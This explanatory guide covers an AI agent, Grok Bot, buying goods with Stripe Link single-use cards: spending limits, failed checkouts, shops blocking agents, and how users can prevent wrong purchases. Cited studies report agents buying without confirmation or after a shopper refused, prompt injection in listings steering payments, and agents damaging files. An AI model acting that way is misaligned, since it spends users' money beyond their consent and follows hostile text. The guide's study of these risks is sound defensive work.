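Many shops first check a card with an authorization of $1 or less and never collect the money. Stripe allows one such test on a single-use card without cancelling the card. If the shop collects the small amount, that charge counts as the card's one payment.

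Link's cards probably follow these rules, but Stripe hasn't published their exact settings. Vellum tells its users that a failed checkout uses up the card and that the assistant must send a new spend request. This may be how Vellum's assistant recovers from failures rather than a Link rule.

The exception to single use is a *force post*, in which a merchant submits a charge without asking for authorization. In Stripe's example, a single-use card has already been charged $15 when a merchant force-posts another $5. Stripe has cancelled the card by then, but the second charge still goes through because card network rules require it. Someone on the cardholder's side may then have to dispute it.

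#### The approved amount

Stripe's list of errors for agents includes charges above the approved amount, so Link enforces this limit at authorization. But a merchant's final charge can be higher. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a merchant that gets authorization for $75 and then charges $92.

Card networks let merchants in some trades charge more than the approved amount, partly so that customers can add tips. *Handle Overcaptures*, by the card issuer Airwallex, puts the limit at 20% extra for restaurants and taxis. Airwallex has to honour these charges, and Link's cards are probably subject to similar rules. If so, a restaurant order approved at $50 could cost $60. Users who are charged more than they approved can contact Link Support.

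#### The currency

On Stripe's issuing service, a shop may be able to charge a card in a currency other than the card's own. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes a limit in the card's currency, and Stripe converts foreign charges to that currency before comparing them with the limit.

If Link works the same way, a British shop could charge the $131.00 card in pounds. At $1.30 to the pound, a £95 charge ($123.50) would fit the limit, but a £105 charge ($136.50) would fail.

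#### The merchant

There is little evidence that only the shop named in the spend request can charge the card. When Stripe announced the integration with Meta's Muse, it described the card as "scoped to the approved purchase", which could mean that the card is limited to one shop or only that it is limited to one payment of a set amount.

Stripe's issuing service can restrict cards by country or type of business. Restricting them to a particular merchant's ID was still in private preview in May 2026. A company that issues cards can also build its own check. Stripe sends the company the details of each attempted charge, and the company has two seconds by default to approve or decline it. Link could use this to compare the shop's name with the spend request, but Stripe doesn't say that it does. Stripe's list of errors for agents also has no entry for a charge from the wrong shop.

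Users should assume that someone with the card number could use it at another shop. Even a strict check that the shop matches the one in the request wouldn't catch a fake shop if the Bot had named it there.

#### The period of validity

Link sets a time when each card stops working, according to Stripe's *Creating Payment Credentials*, a set of instructions for agents. Stripe's example and Vellum both give twelve hours. The period starts with the request, so a user who takes 20 minutes to approve it leaves the Bot 11 hours and 40 minutes to use the card.

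The deadline applies to the shop's request for authorization. If the shop gets authorization shortly before it, the shop can still capture the payment several days later.

### Link's limits on the whole account

Separate spending limits apply to the user's account. An agent can look up the most it may spend per transaction, per day and over thirty days, and how much of each limit the user has used. An account may lack one or more of these limits.

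According to Link's FAQ, the limits vary with the user's purchases and the agent, and can't be increased. Grok Bot users may therefore have different limits from people who use another agent. The FAQ also has the limit resetting daily, which is incomplete if the account also has a thirty-day limit.

The most specific published limit is $500 per request. Stripe's command-line guide gave this figure in May, and Vellum gives the same one. Stripe's fuller developer guide has no fixed figure, so the limit may have changed or may now depend on the account. If the $500 limit still applies, it would block the $13,100 request from a Bot that got the currency unit wrong, but it would also stop a Bot from buying a $900 laptop with one Link card. Vellum suggests splitting larger purchases into smaller requests, which only works if the shop accepts several payments for one order.

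### Why the number still needs care

A thief who gets the number may still be able to use it until the Bot pays, and Stripe warns agents that a leak could lead to charges "the user cannot reverse". The thief may have only a minute or two if the Bot pays straight after approval, but could have most of the twelve hours if the Bot gets stuck at the checkout.

Stripe gives extra instructions for hosted agents, which, like Grok Bot, run on a company's servers. When an agent uses the command-line tool to get a card, the tool can print the full number, security code and billing address as text. The agent's software may pass that text to the language model and save it in conversation transcripts and logs. People or programs not involved in the purchase could then read it.

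Stripe therefore tells developers to write the card details directly to a protected file. The printed output then contains only the file's location and the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date. Only an administrator or the computer account that created the file can open it. By default, the tool does not overwrite an existing file.

This would help less on Grok Bot's shared computer, because the file permissions restrict access by user account, and several Bots may well run under the same account.

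Grok Bot may not use such a file, since it probably doesn't use the command-line tool. It may instead read the card number directly, as it does with a Vault card in app chats. Vellum's method is safer because its checkout software reads the card from a file, so the number never appears in the conversation.

Stripe also tells agents to hide most of the card number and address when they show card information to the user. Users rarely need the full number, so they have little reason to ask a Bot to post it in the chat or save it in a note. A leaked record could reveal their billing address even after the card stops working.

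### How much could the user lose?

Suppose a thief gets the card number for the $131.00 shoe order. The table compares the possible losses, before any refund, with those from a permanent card that has $5,000 of available credit:

| What the thief gets | Most the thief could normally charge |
| --- | --- |
| The single-use number before the Bot pays | $131.00 |
| The single-use number after the Bot pays | $0 |
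| The permanent card number, before or after the purchase | $5,000, until the owner or issuer blocks the card |

In the first case, the thief's purchase uses up the card, even if it costs only $60, and the Bot's own payment fails. The user may think something went wrong at the shop and approve another $131.00. The two purchases could then total $262.00, and the user would have only one pair of shoes. If the thief spent the $131.00 at a restaurant that then added 20%, the stolen amount would rise to $157.20.

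After the Bot has paid, a thief who finds the card number in an old log can't use it at an ordinary checkout. A dishonest merchant might still try a force post. The approved amount wouldn't cap that charge, because a force post skips the authorization step where Link would refuse it.

With the permanent card, the thief could place the same shoe order 38 times, totaling $4,978. The number would also keep working for months or years unless someone blocked the card. The single-use card therefore helps mostly after the purchase, when copies of its number in shop databases, transcripts and logs are nearly useless to a thief.

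The user may be able to recover some of the money in each case. Link caps its own refunds for single-use cards at $500 or the transaction price, whichever is lower, so the cap would cover the $131.00.

### What the card doesn't limit

The card doesn't stop the Bot from buying the wrong shoes, and Stripe's terms hold the user responsible even if a model's hallucination caused the mistake.

A dishonest seller can take the full approved amount and send nothing. If the Bot requests $150.00 to allow for unknown tax on a $131.00 order, the seller could take the extra $19.00 too. The single-use limit mainly prevents the seller from charging the card again.

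The card also does little to protect the buyer's privacy. Link's terms let Link share the user's name, email address, phone number, billing address, delivery address, and the last four digits of saved cards and bank accounts with the agent. The agent can pass personal data to the shop. A fake shop may receive a name and home address from the order form even if the payment fails. Disconnecting the agent doesn't erase the information it already has.

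### When a shop needs to charge again

Single-use cards work well at shops that request one authorization and then send the goods, but badly at shops that save the card to charge it later.

With a $15 monthly subscription, the first payment would use up the card, so Stripe should decline the second. The banking app Revolut doesn't allow recurring payments, subscriptions or deposits on its own single-use cards, according to its *Limits for single-use virtual cards*. Stripe's guide has no such rule for Link, and Vellum mentions renewing a subscription as a task for its assistant. Renewals could work if the user approves a new card each time.

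A free trial would probably end in a declined payment too. The service might test the card with a $1 authorization on the first day and try to charge the full price two weeks later, long after the card has stopped working. But a declined payment doesn't necessarily cancel the subscription, and the user may still owe money under the seller's terms. Canceling with the seller is safer.

Some subscriptions bought through Link may not stop by themselves. Stripe's developer guide includes a subscription purchase that uses a Link Pay Token instead of a card. Under Stripe's consumer terms, disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved.

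Deposits cause a similar problem. Suppose a hotel takes $100 at booking and $300 on arrival. The first charge uses up the card, even if the user approved the full $400, so the user needs another way to pay the balance. Pre-orders fail if the shop waits until shipping to request authorization, since that may be weeks after the card's twelve hours are over.

A single-use card may still work for an order that ships in several parcels. Some sellers can capture one authorization in parts through a Stripe feature called *multicapture*. A shop could get authorization for $131.00, then collect $120.00 when it sends the shoes and $11.00 when it sends a pair of socks. The shop doesn't need a second authorization, so the single-use limit shouldn't prevent the second payment. But if the shop requests a separate authorization for each parcel, the first one uses up the card and the second fails.

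Spendesk, which issues single-use cards to businesses, reports problems with split charges and with small test authorizations that push the total above the card's balance. It suggests setting a slightly higher budget to cover the tests. With Link, the user would then have to approve more than the order costs and trust the shop not to take the difference. A higher amount wouldn't help when a shop charges separately for each parcel, because the card would still allow only one payment.

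## When the checkout fails or the price changes

A purchase can fail after the user has approved it. The shop may add tax, the user's bank may require an identity check, or the website may block the Bot. Stripe documents the payment errors for all agents that use Link. SpaceXSI covers blocked websites and logins, but it doesn't explain how Grok Bot handles Link's errors, so users can only assume that it follows Stripe's rules.

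### The total is higher than the approved amount

Some checkouts show tax or shipping only after the buyer enters card details. This is a problem for an agent, which gets a card only after the user has approved an amount. In the running-shoes example, $7.20 in sales tax added at that point would raise the total from the approved $131.00 to $138.20, and Link would decline the charge.

If the Bot hasn't paid yet, it can try to raise the limit. Stripe describes the process as follows:

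1. The agent updates the spend request to the new total, $138.20. If it sent only the difference, it would be asking for a limit of $7.20.
2. The user approves the request again.
3. Link increases the authorization by $7.20, so the same single-use card covers the whole order.

An update can also change the shop's web address, the currency, the payment method and the list of items. The user should therefore read the whole request again, even if the Bot mentions only the tax.

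Stripe warns that an increase may fail but doesn't list the reasons. The user's bank might refuse to reserve more money, or the new total might exceed one of Link's spending limits. If the increase fails, the request stays valid for $131.00, which doesn't cover the order. Stripe advises the agent to cancel it and create a new one for $138.20. If the bank is slow to release the first amount, the user could briefly have $269.20 reserved.

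The Bot can't raise the card's limit after a successful payment, because the card works only once. If the shop later asks for the missing $7.20, the Bot needs a separate spend request, and the shop has to accept a second payment.

The Bot might also miss the tax and submit the order. Link would decline the $138.20 charge, and Stripe tells agents to respond with a new request for the correct amount. Checking the final total before pressing the order button is better, because the Bot can still update the old request at that point.

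### Link asks the user to do something

Some problems change the spend request's status to "requires action", which Stripe distinguishes from a decline. Link gives the agent a message to show the user and sometimes the address of a Stripe page where the user can fix the problem.

| What the user sees | What to do | Which request the Bot uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 3D Secure check | Complete the check | The same one |
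| A 3D Secure check that the user didn't complete | Ask the Bot to try again | A new one |
| A declined card or bank account | Choose another payment method | A new one |
| A payment method with outdated details | Update the details | A new one |
| No eligible payment method | Add one to Link | A new one, after the user has added it |
| An identity check | Complete the check | A new one, after the check |
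| A charge above the approved amount | Approve the correct total | A new one |
| An instruction to contact Link Support | Contact support | A new one, after support has resolved the problem |

*3D Secure* is an extra identity check that a card issuer can require during an online payment. The issuer may send the cardholder a code or ask for confirmation in its banking app. When the issuer of the underlying card requires 3D Secure, the Bot should send the user to the Stripe page and keep checking the status of the same spend request. The request resumes on its own after the user passes. Stripe currently lists no other problem where the request resumes this way.

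A 3D Secure check can also appear in the shop's checkout. Grok Bot then hands control of its computer to the user, as it does for any bank card verification. The user should enter the code on the verification page and keep it out of the chat.

If a payment method is declined, the agent has to make a new request, even if another card in the wallet has enough money. Stripe tells the agent to ask the user which payment method to use instead. The agent can also look up why the payment failed, including the issuer's decline code when there is one. If the Bot passes this on, it saves the user from trying the same card again.

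The identity checks concern the user's Link account, and one of them involves a Social Security number. Before shopping, agents can check whether Link requires verification, so the user can complete it first instead of approving a purchase that can't go through.

When the table calls for a new request, the old one expires by itself. Stripe tells agents to stop checking it and not to cancel it before making the new one. If an attempt to increase the amount fails, however, the old request still works at its original amount until the agent cancels it.

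### The Bot doesn't get an answer

Suppose the Bot requests $131.00 from Link, Link creates the spend request, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The Bot has no confirmation that the spend request exists. If it tries again, the user may receive two approval notifications for one pair of shoes and approve both.

An *idempotency key* prevents this. The agent attaches this label, such as "purchase-attempt-a1b2c3d4" in Stripe's example, to the request. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, Link returns its original response instead of creating a second request. The agent has to use the same key for every retry of that purchase, because a retry with a new key could create a second request. It has to choose a different key for the next purchase.

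The key covers only the request to Link. If the connection drops after the Bot presses the shop's order button, the shop may accept the order even though the Bot never sees a confirmation. The single-use card should stop a second charge to the same number, but it can't stop the Bot from requesting another card and ordering the shoes again.

After a timeout, the user should check the shop's order history and Link Activity before approving anything else. If the order history shows the shoes, the purchase went through, even if the Bot reports an error. If Link shows a payment but the shop has no order, the user should contact the shop or Link Support.

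An email from the shop is useful evidence too, although it can take a few minutes to arrive.

### The shop wants a login or a CAPTCHA

A shop may require an account or show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people apart from programs. To log in, Grok Bot first tries the details saved in Vault, then a connected password manager, and then asks the user with a Secure Form. If the shop emails a one-time code, the Bot can look for it in its own inbox, or in the user's Gmail or Outlook if connected.

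SpaceXSI says the user is also needed for passkeys, single sign-on (logging in through another account), QR codes, approvals on another device and sites that explicitly require a human. The Bot also hands over a CAPTCHA "it couldn't get past", which implies that it may try to solve one itself. The company's FAQ is stricter, stating that the Bot should leave CAPTCHAs to the user and not bypass them.

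When the Bot gets stuck, the chat shows a Computer card marked "Action needed". The user can then:

1. Choose "Take over" to control the Bot's browser.
2. Complete only the step that stopped the Bot.
3. Wait for the next page to load.
4. Choose "I'm done" and tell the Bot to continue from there.

Face ID, fingerprint logins and passkeys saved on the user's phone or laptop don't work on the Bot's computer, according to SpaceXSI's *Troubleshooting*, last updated 19 November 2026. A password with a code may work instead. On Mac and Windows, users can also turn on support for a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

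This restriction applies to websites that the Bot opens. The user still approves Link's spend request on their own device, where Face ID and passkeys work normally.

A guest checkout, where the shop offers one, avoids leaving an account signed in on the shared computer after a takeover.

### The website won't load or blocks the Bot

Many Bots reach the internet from the same network addresses. Cursor's *Configure TLS-inspecting proxies*, a guide for company networks, calls these "shared static egress IPs", meaning they don't change and aren't reserved for one user. A shop that recognises the addresses can block every Bot that uses them, including one that has done nothing wrong. The user may then see a timeout, a security error or a page that never finishes loading, even though the same page opens on their own laptop.

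Resetting the cloud computer doesn't help, because the new one uses the same network. SpaceXSI instead recommends the "Route traffic through this computer" option under Settings → Computer → Your computer. The Bot's browser still runs in the cloud, but its traffic goes through the user's desktop, so the shop sees the user's network address.

The setting works only for new connections and only while the Grok Bot desktop app is open, so a routine that shops overnight would need the desktop to stay on. A company administrator can also lock the setting.

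The same page has a second setting, "Execution on this computer", which lets a Bot run commands on the user's desktop. Shopping in a browser shouldn't need it, so users have little reason to allow it for that.

Rerouting is a reasonable fix when a shop's security system wrongly flags a cloud address as an attack. It is more doubtful when the shop has explicitly refused AI agents, because the shop may still recognise the Bot by its behaviour and the user could be breaking the terms of their account. In that case, buying the item in person or from another shop is safer.

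If a checkout blocks the Bot after the user has approved the payment, the Bot should cancel the unused spend request. Agents can also report the failure to Stripe, which uses these reports to find checkouts that need improving. Stripe's labels for these failures include CAPTCHAs, required logins, anti-bot scripts and limits on how often a visitor can load pages. A report can describe every step the agent took, but Stripe tells agents to leave out the buyer's personal data.

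### Is Amazon blocking Grok Bot?

On 11 October 2026, Kuai Keji's Chinese-language article *Musk says you can shop with Grok by photographing a credit card* reported a claim on X that Amazon had begun blocking Grok. Musk replied that Grok would find another way to buy things and had just ordered his Lego directly from LEGO's website. The order shows that the Bot could buy the same product from another shop, but not that it could get past a block on Amazon.

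Stronger evidence appeared on 15 October, when an X user posted a screenshot of a warning from Amazon. According to Zimubang's Chinese-language article *Amazon, the strictest father of agents* (2026), Amazon told the user that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the terms they had accepted. The user's Bot could no longer open Amazon's website. Musk suggested letting it shop elsewhere, where it might find lower prices.

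That advice doesn't help with tasks such as Amazon returns, which no other shop can process. One user had a Bot that handled them. The user proposed an "X Shop", and Musk replied that perhaps his companies should start an Amazon competitor. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) also traced the story to an X user's claim.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson has said that apps that shop for customers at other companies' stores should identify themselves and respect each store's decision on whether to take part. The statement quoted by Zimubang doesn't name Grok Bot, so the evidence for a block comes from the bot's users. A block is still very likely, because the screenshot fits Amazon's treatment of other agents.

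Meta's assistant Muse is the clearest comparison because it also pays through Link. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, less than two weeks after its release. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. A single-use card does not help here because the blocked agent never reaches the checkout.

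Amazon may yet change its policy. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". ITHome's Chinese-language article *Amazon doesn't rule out allowing outside AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that on 17 November Jassy told a conference that the company hadn't permanently ruled them out. The article's headline adds the condition that they offer a good customer experience.

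For now, Grok Bot users will probably have to place Amazon orders themselves. The Bot can still look for the same item at other retailers, some of which accept agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

### Why some shops refuse agents

Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta hadn't told it about Muse in advance, Muse didn't identify itself as an agent while browsing, and Muse seemed to collect and keep customers' login details. Meta replied that Muse can't see passwords or payment information, which it keeps in protected storage.

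Amazon also has commercial reasons. An agent that compares products across the web doesn't need to look at Amazon's recommendations or sponsored listings, and Amazon's advertising revenue was $68.6 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* adds that outside agents threaten Amazon's direct relationship with shoppers and its control over the data it uses to increase sales. These motives would give Amazon a reason to resist even a well-secured agent, though the security concerns may still be valid.

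A shop may also have to deal with an agent's mistakes. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature uses an AI agent to buy from other retailers. The owner of a stationery shop found that Amazon was advertising a large version of a stress ball that the shop sold only in a small size. Customers received the small one and asked the shop for refunds. Amazon lets retailers opt out, but several independent shops told Bloomberg they had never asked to be included. Amazon expects outside agents to get a shop's consent first, but its own agent doesn't always do so.

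US courts have given Amazon only limited help. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity for computer fraud over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon complained that Comet didn't disclose when an agent was shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (March 2026). The court ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court reversed the order in August. It reasoned that, on the evidence so far, the users were accessing Amazon and Perplexity's agent was their tool. In September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case.

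The ruling didn't give agents a right to shop on Amazon, which can still enforce its terms of use. Amazon relied on those terms against Muse, as Manic (2026) explained in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Websites normally use a robots.txt file to list the automated visitors they don't want, but the file identifies visitors by name, and Muse had no name for Amazon to list.

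Other companies see agents as a source of sales. Shopify, which earns money when stores on its platform sell something, opened its catalogue of more than a billion products to more agents on 13 October. Compatible agents can search the catalogue, fill a cart and pay with Shop Pay. For Grok Bot users, Shopify stores are therefore a more promising alternative to Amazon than shops that haven't blocked agents yet.

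### Signed requests that identify an agent

Any program can use a well-known agent's name, so the name alone is weak proof of identity. *Web Bot Auth* lets an agent prove its identity with a digital signature.

The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent's software signs its requests to a website with the private key, and the website checks each signature with the public key. A program without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so the website can tell the real agent from an imitation. The website can then let the agent in, limit what it does or refuse it.

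Link's command-line tool, Link CLI, already uses Web Bot Auth to verify itself, according to its entry in Cloudflare's directory. The entry describes the tool as an intermediary that forwards requests for another agent or a person. Cloudflare runs security services for many websites, so its recognition of the tool could help Link CLI get past filters that stop unknown bots.

The entry covers the command-line tool but not Grok Bot's browser, which visits the shop and fills in the order form. SpaceXSI's advice on blocked websites doesn't mention signed requests. A shop may therefore see Grok Bot as an unidentified visitor from a cloud network, even though Link has issued a valid card for the purchase.

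If Grok Bot signed its requests, shops that welcome agents could admit it without also admitting every program on the same network. A signature would also address Amazon's complaint that agents don't identify themselves. But it wouldn't prove that the user wanted the purchase or that Grok Bot would order the right item. Amazon could also use the signature to block Grok Bot more accurately.

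## Preventing the wrong purchase

The order can be wrong even when the shop accepts the Bot and the user approves the right amount. Link limits how much the Bot can spend, but the Bot chooses the product, size and seller.

### Where the user could notice a mistake

Suppose a user wants trail running shoes in US size 9 and approves $138.20, the full price with shipping and tax. The order could still go wrong in several ways:

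| Problem | Example | Where the user could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstood instruction | The Bot reads "size 9" as a UK size, which is a larger shoe | In the cart, if it shows the sizing system |
| Poor comparison | The Bot takes the first suitable pair, although another shop sells it for $20 less | Only by looking at other shops before approving |
| Deceptive listing | The photos show a well-known brand, but the seller ships a copy | In the seller's ratings or outside reviews, or when the parcel arrives |
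| Prompt injection | Text on a web page leads the Bot to another seller or makes it add an item | In the web address, the cart or the total |
| Inaccurate spend request | The request describes size 9, but the cart contains size 6 | Only by comparing the request with the cart |

The cart shows most of these mistakes, but not a poor comparison or a convincing fake. In those two cases, the user can overpay or receive a counterfeit even when the chat, the cart and the spend request all match.

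### How well AI agents compare products

Researchers have tested AI shopping agents in simulated shops, but none of the studies described here tested Grok Bot. Some results may still apply, because Grok Bot sometimes uses models from outside providers.

Two studies from 2025 tested how AI agents choose products. The models they tested are now old, but the experiments show what can go wrong. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions and labels. Because the changes were random, any difference in what the agents bought came from the page, not from the product's quality.

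The position on the page had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Labels and ratings mattered as well. The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
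| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were sceptical of advertising but trusted the shop's own recommendation label, which the researchers had assigned at random. Outside the experiment, trusting such a label can be sensible, since a recommended product may well be good.

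Sellers could also gain from rewording a listing. In the study, when a second AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had to ask businesses for offers. It simulated customers looking for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, and each customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

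The agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Newer models may be better at comparing products. Allouah and colleagues found that agents had improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but still favoured certain positions on the page. Model updates also changed which products the agents preferred. Grok Bot picks a model for each task, so the same request could lead to different shoes a month later.

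For an expensive purchase, it is better to compare the options in a separate task first. The user can ask the Bot for several options with links and full prices, open the links, and choose one before telling the Bot to buy anything.

### Agents that buy too readily

An agent can find a suitable product but buy it when it should have asked the shopper first. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed shopping tasks by Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly 80% of the errors at the "buy now" step were purchases the agent made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had refused.

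Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested sixteen models from four vendors on clothing purchases and hotel bookings. They gave each model a description of the shopper, a product and the evidence about it, then changed one detail at a time, such as the price or the return policy. They also varied the shopper's standing instruction, from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match".

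The wording of the instruction made a big difference in clothing cases where the product information was missing or contradictory on a point the shopper cared about, such as fit. The models never bought in these cases with the most cautious instruction, but bought about 40% of the time with the most permissive one. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

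The models also bought the product 89% of the time when its description made clear that it didn't suit the shopper's taste. Fifteen volunteers and researchers judged the same cases from the shopper's point of view. Even when everything about the product was favourable, they opposed buying without asking in 37 of their 63 answers.

The experiment's prompt pushed the models toward buying by telling them that the shopper didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that a recommendation alone left the task unfinished. But many real requests to a Bot imply the same things. "Just get me some decent running shoes," for example, is close to the experiment's permissive wording.

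### Prompt injection in a purchase

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's instruction and the shop's page as text, and has to work out which parts are commands. A dishonest seller can put fake instructions in a product description.

Bansal and colleagues included such text in some business descriptions, along with fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, but the strongest injection in the restaurant market got that business an average of 1.6 of three possible payments.

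These differences matter for Grok Bot because the user can't choose a model that resists attacks well. The approved amount limits the damage, but if the user has approved $138.20 for shoes, an attacker can still lead the Bot to a bad pair at that price.

SpaceXSI's main published defence is Auto Review's rule that web and email text doesn't count as the user's request. The company also labels each email a Bot reads to show whether it came from the user or someone else.

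The rule should work best when the injected instruction is unusual for the task, such as sending a file to a stranger while the Bot is buying shoes. It may work less well when the injected text only changes which shoes the Bot chooses. Because the user did ask for shoes, an order from the attacker's shop can look like the requested purchase. Auto Review is more likely to detect the difference if the user has named the shop.

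### How carefully people approve

Approval works well against charges the user recognises as wrong. A user buying shoes will probably refuse a $900 request, and so will a user who hasn't asked for anything. Approval works less well when the description is plausible and the user is in a hurry.

The best measurement comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

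The third group let the largest share of unrequested actions through. Its members wrote four rules each, 140 in total, so there were 35 of them, and together they faced 245 unrequested actions. About 60% of these (148) went ahead. Yan's comparison of the groups implies rates of about 40% for the people who approved each action and about 46% for the model.

People who looked at every action still accepted roughly two in five of those they hadn't asked for. The rules didn't help much because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They then tended to say yes, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. An "Ask first" rule in Grok Bot similarly makes the Bot stop, but the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the card.

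Fewer prompts may not make people more careful. The third group saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, but still accepted more of the unrequested actions. The groups also differed in other ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the difference.

There is better evidence that constant prompts lead people to stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that people may keep pressing "allow" out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so repeated approvals don't prove they trust the agent.

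Link's approval requests have some advantages over the prompts in these studies. The user normally gets one per purchase, and it shows an amount of real money, while Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake. Face ID or a passkey also makes an accidental tap less likely. But these checks only confirm who is approving, and a tired user can complete them without reading the request.

The Bot may also have influenced the user before the request arrives. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) tested whether AI could steer shoppers toward sponsored products. Across two experiments with 2,012 people, many more chose sponsored e-books when an AI actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results, according to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The shoppers weren't clearly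 less satisfied, at least as measured by whether they preferred to keep the book or take a dollar.

If Grok Bot relies on a misleading listing, it may recommend the product as persuasively as a bot that promotes sponsored products would. A user who trusts the recommendation has less reason to question the charge. Nothing suggests that Grok Bot itself promotes sponsored products.

### One computer for all the Bots

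A separate shopping Bot helps keep purchases organised, but it doesn't isolate mistakes from a user's email or work, because all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer. SpaceXSI notes that they even share the credentials used by command-line programs.

A bad purchase could start with a Bot that never shops. For example, a research Bot might read a deceptive review site and save a file recommending a particular seller. When the shopping Bot later opens the file to continue the work, the false claim appears to come from another Bot, and the user may not know its original source. Auto Review shouldn't treat the file as the user's request, but the shopping Bot may still rely on it when choosing a product.

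Shopping carts can cause a simpler mix-up. Many shops link the cart to the account or browser session, which the Bots share. If one Bot leaves socks in the cart and another checks out with shoes at the same shop, the order may contain both. The user would see the extra item in the cart or notice that the total is too high.

The separation between users is much stronger. Cursor gives each user a virtual machine with its own kernel and memory, so a stranger's compromised Bot shouldn't be able to reach the user's files. Cursor recommends a separate Cursor user for work that needs its own computer and logins. A second account for shopping would isolate it from email, but few people are likely to want one just for that purpose.

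A more practical option is to reduce what the Bots share. The user can sign out of shops after a purchase, empty old carts, delete notes that no longer matter and pause routines that read untrusted pages. Deleting the shopping Bot isn't enough, because its files and browser sessions stay on the computer.

### What the built-in checks miss

Watching the Bot's screen is the most direct way to catch a wrong size. But the Bot keeps working while the user watches, so watching prevents a wrong purchase only if the user takes control in time or has told the Bot to stop before paying.

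Auto Review can stop an action even when the user isn't watching. Cursor describes it as an independent review model, so the Bot doesn't simply approve its own plan. Shimizu and colleagues found that a separate check of this kind can work. A second, cheaper model judged whether the product information answered the shopper's concern, and replaced the purchase with a question if it didn't. This eliminated purchases on weak evidence for all sixteen models. With the most permissive instruction, the check led to roughly a quarter as many questions as a rule to confirm every purchase.

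That result doesn't show how well Auto Review works. The researchers call their checker a proof of concept. It answered one narrow question, and they tested it on cases built around that question. Auto Review has to judge every kind of action, and SpaceXSI doesn't describe a specific check that the shoes in the cart are the ones the user wanted.

Stripe recommends a stricter method for developers. Its *Agentic payments for marketplaces* describes a refrigerator that orders groceries. Before the refrigerator can pay, ordinary software checks the seller, items, quantities, total, delivery and any substitutions in the final checkout against the household's rules. The software then approves the order, refuses it or asks a person. For example, the shop might replace the usual milk with a larger carton, and the total might rise from $23.84 to $26.10. If that breaks a rule, the refrigerator's agent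 can't accept the change.

Stripe advises against letting a language model decide whether a payment is allowed, though a model may help write these rules. Fixed rules give the same result every time, and text on a web page can't override them. Link's cap on the charge is one such rule, but it only covers the amount. Grok Bot has no comparable published check for the item, size or delivery date.

### A model instruction

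Users can't add Stripe's software check to Grok Bot, but they can write its conditions into the request. SpaceXSI recommends telling a Bot which actions it may take and where it must stop. For the running shoes, with an invented brand and shop, the instruction could be:

> Buy one pair of Ridgeway Trail 4 running shoes in black, men's US size 9, regular width. Buy only from example-store.com, and only if Example Store is the seller. The total, including tax, shipping and fees, must be no more than $140.00. The shoes must arrive by Friday, 18 December 2026, and I must be able to return them for a refund. Don't add anything else to the order. Pay with Link. If the shop's pages don't clearly confirm all of this, stop and ask me. Don't choose a substitute. Before you ask Link for money, stop at the final checkout page, list the item, size, seller, total and delivery date, and wait for my answer.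 If you pay and don't see an order confirmation, ask me before ordering again.

Each condition prevents a different error:

| Condition | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model, colour and quantity | The Bot buys a similar shoe, last year's version or two pairs |
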